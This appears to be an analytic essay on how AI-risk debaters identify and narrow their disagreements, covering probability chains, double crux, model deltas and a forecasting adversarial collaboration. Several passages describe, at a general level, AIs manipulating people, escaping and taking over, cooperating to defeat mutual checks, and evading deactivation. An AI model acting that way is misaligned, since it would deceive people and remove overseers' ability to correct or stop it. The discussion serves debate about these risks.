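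It isn't a mistake to multiply probabilities if each one really assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The difficulty is that people don't raise the later ones enough. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard, in which case each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely, and 0.6⁶ is about 5%. But the true chance of all six is

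½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%

because the steps tend to happen together. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, and the second has a 75% chance. By the sixth, it is 90%. A forecaster who keeps writing down 60% has ignored what the earlier steps revealed.

Soares may have caught himself doing this. His estimates gave 77% when he split the argument into three premises and 69% when he used all six. These were quick guesses rounded to the nearest 5%, so the difference shows little about other people. His 69% also shows that using six premises doesn't necessarily lead to a low answer.

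He suggested breaking down survival in the same way. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own figures. But someone who found both chains convincing would have given 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival. That leaves 72.5% unaccounted for, so they would know that at least one chain was wrong. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint. It favors asking how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one particular catastrophe.

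Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to go right. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying fact drives several steps, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, that fact should be its own premise. This is good advice, but a writer can follow it only if they already know what drives the steps. In the example above, the forecaster should have started by asking whether alignment is hard, but someone without a model of the subject might never think to start there.

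### Feynman's brick

Readers can interpret a premise differently even when it has an exact probability. Yudkowsky complained about vagueness more broadly in a November 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, saying he thought optimists about AI stay optimistic by never describing anything in enough detail.

His example was "an AGI that just helps humans". When someone asks how powerful it is, the optimist imagines it handing over recipes for nanotechnology and says it could save the world. When someone asks how safe it is, the optimist imagines it giving a mathematician a hint and says it is perfectly safe. The optimist never has to describe a single system that is both that powerful and that safe. Similarly, a builder who promises to "stabilise the ground" might be thinking of a little cement when the buyer asks about the price, and of deep concrete piles when asked whether it will last.

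Yudkowsky took the remedy from a story of Richard Feynman's. Feynman was sitting in on a class discussing "essential objects", and he asked whether a brick was one. He meant to go on to the inside of the brick, which nobody ever sees because breaking a brick only makes new surfaces. He didn't get that far because everyone in the room had a different idea of what it would mean for a brick to be an essential object.

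Yudkowsky asked what a safe, narrow AI that helps with alignment research would do. Shah suggested that one might label the parts of a neural network in terms people can understand, another might rewrite a network as readable code, and a third might search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that these were clever ways to look inside existing systems, but far from a brilliant machine that provides a safer design. Even if they worked, he said, people might learn that an AI was planning to kill them and still have no way to make one that wasn't. Shah agreed that it was useful to separate the two meanings, but he had meant the modest one all along, so vagueness couldn't explain his optimism.

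Shah also said that stories of doom seemed just as vague. He could picture a superintelligence killing everyone, but he wanted to know how people had built it and why it had turned out so badly misaligned. In response, Yudkowsky described a system that learns from video games, puzzles, robots and huge amounts of text. While its makers argue about whether to let it trade stocks, it gets better at planning, works out that some of its problems involve people, and begins to manipulate them. The company recognises this as a warning sign but can only hide the symptom, and meanwhile the technology gets easier for everyone else to build.

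Shah accepted most of this for the sake of argument, and the story helped them find what they disagreed about. He suggested training an AI on situations where it is too weak to do harm and people can judge its behaviour. Yudkowsky expected its abilities, but not its willingness to accept correction, to carry over to more dangerous situations. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He pointed out that Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a claim that a robot trained only on blue cars was bound to drive red ones badly. Yudkowsky then referred him back to the abstract arguments in the Ngo logs, which Shah had already read.

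Christiano has found pessimists switching between two meanings in the same way. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says people can't use AIs to check each other once the AIs can cooperate by reasoning about one another's code. Christiano thinks early systems will be too messy to do this. He also thinks Yudkowsky switches between claiming that AIs will cooperate and claiming that people can't train them to act as checks, when the argument needs both claims. Someone who hears "the AIs will work together" may picture today's chatbots when asked how soon this could happen, but superintelligences when asked whether anyone could stop it.

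Yudkowsky's test therefore applies to both sides, but a good concrete example would do more for the optimist. If Shah described one plan that would clearly work, he would refute the claim that no plan can. One story of disaster shows only that disaster is possible. To show that it's nearly certain, Yudkowsky has to explain what every plan has in common, which requires going back to abstractions. Christiano made a similar point when he complained that Yudkowsky objects to particular versions of a research idea, although future researchers will get to choose the version.

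Details make a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen, so a reader who takes the story as a forecast will overestimate its likelihood. The story is more useful as a concrete example for working out what the general claim means.

### Parables for the public

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for readers who have never heard of corrigibility. They open chapters with parables and spend the middle of the book on a story about an AI that escapes and takes over. In one parable, intelligent birds care deeply about having the correct number of stones in a nest and find it hard to believe that another intelligent species might not care at all. Within a few pages, readers can see that a clever mind needn't share their values, and they can probably apply the idea to minds the book never mentions. The parable doesn't help them estimate how likely a particular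 way of training an AI is to produce such a mind.

Specialists divided over the book roughly along these lines. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. He was happy to recommend the book but wasn't persuaded of its thesis, because he thought it failed to address crucial counterarguments. The philosopher Will MacAskill was more disappointed. He thought the book relied on a weak analogy with evolution, implicitly assumed a sudden jump in AI progress, and treated any misalignment as catastrophic.

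One critic on LessWrong feared that people at MIRI were putting so much effort into eloquent allegories for the public that they had no time left for the plain technical explanation that might convince experts. He agreed that the situation was terrifying and had given copies of the book to two mathematics professors.

He was discussing an essay in a similar style, which represents an AI as a black shape and its training as a test the shape has to pass. Many very different shapes pass, so nobody knows which one training will produce. The critic objected that training doesn't pick among them at random, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules.

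Suppose a learner sees that no hours of work earn nothing, one hour earns £10 and two hours earn £20. Countless curves pass through those three points, including one that gives £90 for three hours, but a learner who prefers simple rules will draw a straight line and say £30. If the employer pays double after two hours, the right answer is £40. The learner's mistake is predictable, and including some overtime in the examples would correct it. A reader who remembers only that many curves fit the points would expect an unpredictable answer and wouldn't think to look for what the examples had left out.

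The essay's author replied that he believed what he had written, and that a mere tendency towards simplicity didn't solve the problem. A MIRI employee added that nobody yet knows how to choose data that would make an AI safe, so the simplest rule that fits the data could still be lethal. The critic agreed that this could happen, but wanted readers to understand that it was the problem.

The employee also defended writing for the public. He said his time was limited, and he would rather spend it alarming policymakers and voters, who he thought ought to be alarmed, than arguing again with experts whose minds were mostly made up. He still wanted the simple arguments to hold up if a reader dug deeper. Yudkowsky and Soares put longer discussions and answers to objections on a website for readers who wanted more, with a link at the end of each chapter. This is sensible as long as readers follow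 the links. Those who don't may be able to retell the parable of the birds but not to explain to an informed person how much it has to do with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training.

### Showing where a claim comes from

Readers of a list or a parable usually can't tell which claims the author has studied closely and which are hunches. As a remedy, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy advised writers in *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) to start with their main conclusions and link each one to the part of the document that supports it. He also advised them to say which considerations matter most, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have. That support can be weak, such as a vague impression from talking to experts, as long as the writer says so.

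Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that some of his analysis was guaranteed to be mistaken, but he didn't mark the points he trusted least. Doing so would have helped critics see where to start and newcomers see which points to treat as tentative. He could also have explained more about where the points came from. In point 39 he claimed to have worked it all out unprompted, and he later added that writers such as Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had at least convinced him that the subject was important.

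In *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), Elizabeth van Nostrand argued that being easy to argue with is a virtue in writing, separate from being correct. She had spent years checking claims from non-fiction books, which is difficult when an author never clearly states their claims or the evidence behind them. By her standard, Carlsmith's report does well even if 5% is far too low, because Soares could put his own numbers into it and show exactly what changed.

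Writing like this takes time. If a report makes 200 claims and the author spends ten minutes on each, recording its source and their confidence in it, that adds more than 33 hours. Doing it for only the 20 most important claims takes a little over three hours. The result is also duller to read than a story, and fewer people will finish it. Authors who write this clearly are also easier to criticize, because a critic can find their errors in an afternoon, while a vaguer author's errors may go unnoticed for years.

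Expert writers may also be tempted to leave out whatever they can't support with a source. A surveyor who has to justify every line might report the width of the crack but not the feeling that the wall looks wrong, even though that feeling could be the surveyor's best evidence. Muehlhauser's advice lets the surveyor include the feeling, described as "a strong impression, from a few hundred walls". But people who are mistaken about what persuaded them, like the surveyor who credits the width of the crack, will label their claims wrongly.

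## Finding where two people's models differ

Someone who has read Carlsmith's report and Soares's reply can see roughly where the two disagree without learning either man's whole model. There are several methods for finding just the source of a disagreement, which should take less work than passing on everything an expert knows.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind on the disputed question. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a belief that is a crux for both of them.

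Suppose Maya wants to buy the house with the willow and her husband Tom doesn't. They first make sure they are arguing about the same question. "Is it a good house?" is too vague, so they choose "Should we offer the asking price this month?"

Each of them then looks for cruxes alone. Tom starts with the road noise, but when he imagines the same house on a silent street, he still doesn't want it, so the noise isn't a crux. Next he thinks about the crack. If he knew that repairs would cost less than £10,000, he would agree to buy. Maya loves the garden but would accept a smaller one. She would give up on the house, though, if repairs cost more than £10,000, because they couldn't afford them.

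When they compare lists, they see that the cost of repairs would decide the question for both of them. They can stop arguing about the road and the garden and pay an engineer for an estimate. If the engineer can't give one yet, they can ask why they expect different costs. Maya thinks the corner stopped sinking years ago and Tom thinks it is still moving, so they could mount a gauge across the crack and read it after a dry summer.

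Before they spend any money, each should imagine getting the unwelcome answer. If Tom pictures an estimate of £4,000 and still feels reluctant, he hasn't found his real crux. Perhaps he doesn't want to live so far from his friends, in which case an engineer's estimate won't settle the disagreement.

Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, describes the technique as preliminary and tentative. Even if it works well for couples like Maya and Tom, searching for cruxes may help them less than no longer trying to win.

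### Ten weak reasons

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, objected that people's considered beliefs usually rest on many weak reasons, so refuting any single reason would not change their minds.

Suppose Tom starts at even odds on whether the house is a bad buy. He then finds ten independent reasons against it, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together they raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If Maya completely refutes one reason, he is still at 97%. If she shows that it counts just as strongly in the house's favour, he is at 96%. She would have to reverse five of the ten in this way to bring him back to even odds. Tom has no crux to offer her, but if she presses him, he may name one anyway to avoid seeming stubborn.

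Defenders of double crux reply that it mainly suits people who have to decide something together and are willing to spend time on it. If Tom were only 55% against the house, a small change could be enough to change his mind. They also think the search is useful even when it finds no perfect crux, because it directs the conversation towards the reasons that matter most.

Tom's reasons may also be less independent than they look. If six of them assume that the ground is still moving, a gauge that shows no movement would remove all six and lower his confidence from 98% to about 84%. He would still hold his view, but his confidence would fall much more than if he lost only one reason. People can't know in advance whether their reasons share an assumption like this, so looking for one seems worth an hour even if Lewis is usually right.

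### One parameter

John Wentworth, who made the prediction about bacteria, doesn't naturally think in cruxes. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he suggests looking for a delta, his word for a small difference between two models that explains most of the differences in their conclusions. He pictures each person's model of the world as a computer program. Two programs could differ only in one parameter, set to 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and still give very different results in many places.

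For example, Maya and Tom might agree that the corner of the house sinks by a fixed amount each dry month, but Tom thinks it sinks 5 millimetres and Maya thinks 0.3. After a four-month drought, he expects the corner to have dropped 20 millimetres and she expects 1.2. They will therefore disagree about whether the crack will widen, whether the back door will jam, what the insurer will say and what the house will be worth. Finding the number they disagree on would save them from arguing about each of these questions separately.

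Unlike a crux, which is tied to a particular decision, a delta belongs to the whole model. If the bank refuses Maya and Tom a mortgage, agreeing on the number would still change what they expect the door to do, but not whether they buy, so the number would be a delta but not a crux. The cost of repairs was a crux for both of them, but it isn't the delta, because they expect different costs only because they disagree about the number.

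Wentworth's best guess is that his model differs from Yudkowsky's on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that very different minds studying the same world will end up with mostly the same concepts. Wentworth expects it to hold, and he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it.

Wentworth then works out what he would believe if he rejected it too. In that world, people build AI systems far more capable than themselves, whose concepts don't translate into human ones. Nobody can reliably instruct such a system, because it has no faithful equivalent of what the words mean. If it cares about keeping "humans" around, it cares about its own version of the idea, and may replace us with something that fits that version and uses fewer resources. Tools for reading its thoughts give only rough hints. Wentworth considers a 99% chance of doom entirely reasonable under these conditions.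 If human concepts do translate, all these approaches to alignment become possible again.

He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this, so he must put the risk at about 10–20% before he counts any other way things could go wrong.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he did expect some overlap. It wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected concepts to diverge more when they concerned actions, and most of all when they depended on how the thinker itself works. For instance, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like effort. One reader pointed out that this is much milder than point 33 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky calls AI thinking "utterly alien". Wentworth had treated the hypothesis as all or nothing, and his guess led Yudkowsky to say more precisely which concepts worried him.

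The proposed delta may still not be a crux for Yudkowsky. Wentworth says Yudkowsky expects easier problems to kill us before the translation problem does. A commenter guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even one it has a concept for. Wentworth doubted this because he doesn't expect current methods to do that either, and his hopes rest on other methods.

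### Stating the other side's view

Wentworth said he wasn't trying to describe Yudkowsky's view as Yudkowsky would. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of that ability, called the ideological Turing test. To pass, people have to state an opponent's view so well that those who hold it believe one of them wrote it.

Tom could take the test by writing a page in favour of buying the house. Someone mixes it with four pages by people who really would buy it, and judges who share their view try to pick out the impostor. If the judges choose Tom's page about one time in five, they are doing no better than chance and he has passed.

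Passing shows that Tom knows the other side's actual position rather than a caricature of it, including which arguments they find persuasive and how they answer the obvious objections. But he could have memorised all this, like the pupil with the sums, and still be unable to predict their verdict on a house with a flat roof. Passing also gives him no particular reason to agree with them, since a view can be described accurately and still be wrong.

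Failing is hard to interpret too. Tom may have understood the argument perfectly and failed only because he used a word that no enthusiast would use. Wentworth might similarly fail because he kept to his own framing of the problem, and still be right about the delta. Yudkowsky, though, doubted that he could summarise Ngo fairly, which is a more serious problem than using the wrong words.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

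In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to establish what evidence would change each of their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped choose them.

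The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Everyone could argue on an online forum, and pairs of opponents met on video calls to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

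After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking more notice than these three had expected, so they seem to have learned more from the news than from the sceptics.

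The two groups could state each other's case. In a final survey, the concerned group and the sceptics listed much the same arguments for low risk, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong, and much the same arguments for high risk. This was only an informal version of Caplan's test, because no judges tried to tell the impostors from the real believers. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

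### The best crux and its five per cent

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The table gives the median answers for five of them. Before participants considered these events, the median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

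| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
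| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would remove nearly all of the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views. Most sceptics didn't care what five researchers, including Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, came to think. One wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me". Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

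The question about METR did most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, who is concerned and at 22.9%. If METR makes the finding, Yael will go up to 30.5%. If it doesn't, she will go down to 19.4%. Blake stays at about 0.2% either way. The gap of 22.7 percentage points will therefore become about 30 or about 19. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%, which the researchers combine into 22%. The average gap is then

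0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

Even that small expected reduction in the gap occurs only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does. By her own probabilities, Yael expects to stay at 22.9% on average, as any consistent forecaster must. If Blake is right about the finding, 2030 will probably arrive without it, and she will worry a little less.

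The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a question that would persuade most sceptics was unlikely to exist. The concerned group had no such limit, yet none of the 2030 questions would have moved its median member very far in expectation. Lewis would predict this if both sides' beliefs rest on many reasons, although the participants may have missed a better question. Any single event before 2030 may also be weak evidence about the seventy years after it.

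Scholars in other fields report more movement. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said they had learned when a collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. These scholars could run studies together and look at the results, whereas the people arguing about 2100 could only compare forecasts.

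### What has happened since

Most of the questions stay open until 2030. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 probably settle the question of whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems with a yes, though that depends on the exact criteria. The sceptics had put the probability at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. But this result shouldn't bring the two groups much closer, because the concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' estimates differed by even less.

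The concerned group put the chance of a US rule requiring companies to test AI before deployment at 80%, and the sceptics put it at 10%. In September 2026 the government and six companies signed an accord on safety controls, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. So far, the sceptics' forecast is closer. Neither group's median member thought such a rule would affect the risk.

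The opposite happened earlier, in the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

The METR question is harder to judge. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't count as a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked what evading deactivation would involve. It could mean keeping spare copies that start up when one is switched off, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people could therefore give the same forecast with different events in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues also worried that a concerned participant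 might imagine an AI defying a government while a sceptic imagined one that barely met the criteria.

It is hard to tell whether either group has changed its views since 2023. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported that, if AGI arrives this century, its superforecasters expected it in 2047 and its experts in 2050. Superforecasters evidently do not expect AGI much later than experts do. But these were different people answering a different question, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting it to kill people.

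### Different meanings

Two people can close some of the gap between their views by finding out what the other means. On 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano discussed alignment on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of investment in AI would go to alignment, and Alfour predicted 1–5%. Christiano suspected that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed. They had to discuss which research would help before they could learn anything from comparing their percentages.

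They then discussed Christiano's hope that AI could help people supervise AI, with one part of the system proposing plans and another helping people judge them. Alfour asked how the supervising part would learn the techniques the planning part used. Christiano said both would belong to the same model and see the same data, so the supervising part should benefit from whatever the planning part learned.

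Clearing up this misunderstanding exposed another disagreement. Alfour feared that the planner would become part of a larger system of many AIs and their tools and notes, and that this system might pursue something nobody had chosen. They agreed in principle that an AI with something as simple as pencil and paper could disempower everyone without representing that fact anywhere inside itself. But Christiano thought this only moved the problem, because the supervisor should have given a low score to any plan that would create a dangerous system. He wanted to know why the supervisor would fail to do so. Alfour thought people would find it harder to foresee such consequences as systems became more complex.

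They also disagreed about whether AI systems would make failed attempts at seizing power, which events can test. Christiano expected such attempts and thought they would persuade the leading companies to slow down. In his median bad case, concern about the risk would delay AI by one or two years. Alfour thought an AI wouldn't try until it had enough power to succeed.

Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* reports that in September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Companies sometimes slow down when their systems misbehave, as Christiano expected, but no one has shown that these systems were trying to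 seize power, and a delay of weeks is much shorter than a year.

### Different facts or different starting points

In 2025, two rival groups identified a disagreement that time should largely settle. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and may soon kill everyone. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Later that year, authors from both groups published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved.

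Much of the dispute is about what will happen in the next few years, although their titles suggest it is about what sort of thing AI is. Both sides could agree that a sufficiently powerful AI would be extraordinary while conceding little, since anyone can accept that and still doubt that one is coming. If strong AGI arrives, the two groups may well find that they expected different things from it.

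Both groups of Rosenberg's participants thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and they thought societies might choose not to use the AI they had built.

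The sceptics also saw serious risks from AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". As a group, they put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, against 40% for the concerned group. Much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 is therefore about timing.

The timing seems to depend on where each side starts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics thought extinction unlikely because it would take many steps, and the concerned group thought the same about survival. Each side knew the facts the other relied on but weighed them differently, so another eighty hours of reading might not have helped.

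As with the surveyor and the buyer, though, an apparent difference in priors may come from the past cases each side has seen. A superforecaster may have watched hundreds of alarming predictions fail, while an AI researcher may have seen the field repeatedly do what sceptics had called impossible. If so, each group's prior reflects evidence that the other could use, and they might make more progress by going through those cases together than by looking for one more question about 2030.

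Someone could also test these habits of reasoning on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them elsewhere, and whether those people forecast more or less accurately. Researchers could collect a hundred past cases in which a careful argument predicted rapid change but the historical record suggested slow change, then ask both enthusiasts and sceptics of such arguments to forecast the outcomes without knowing them. If the arguments had been right in forty cases, a sceptic who gave them a 5% chance and an enthusiast who gave them 90% would both have to revise their estimates.
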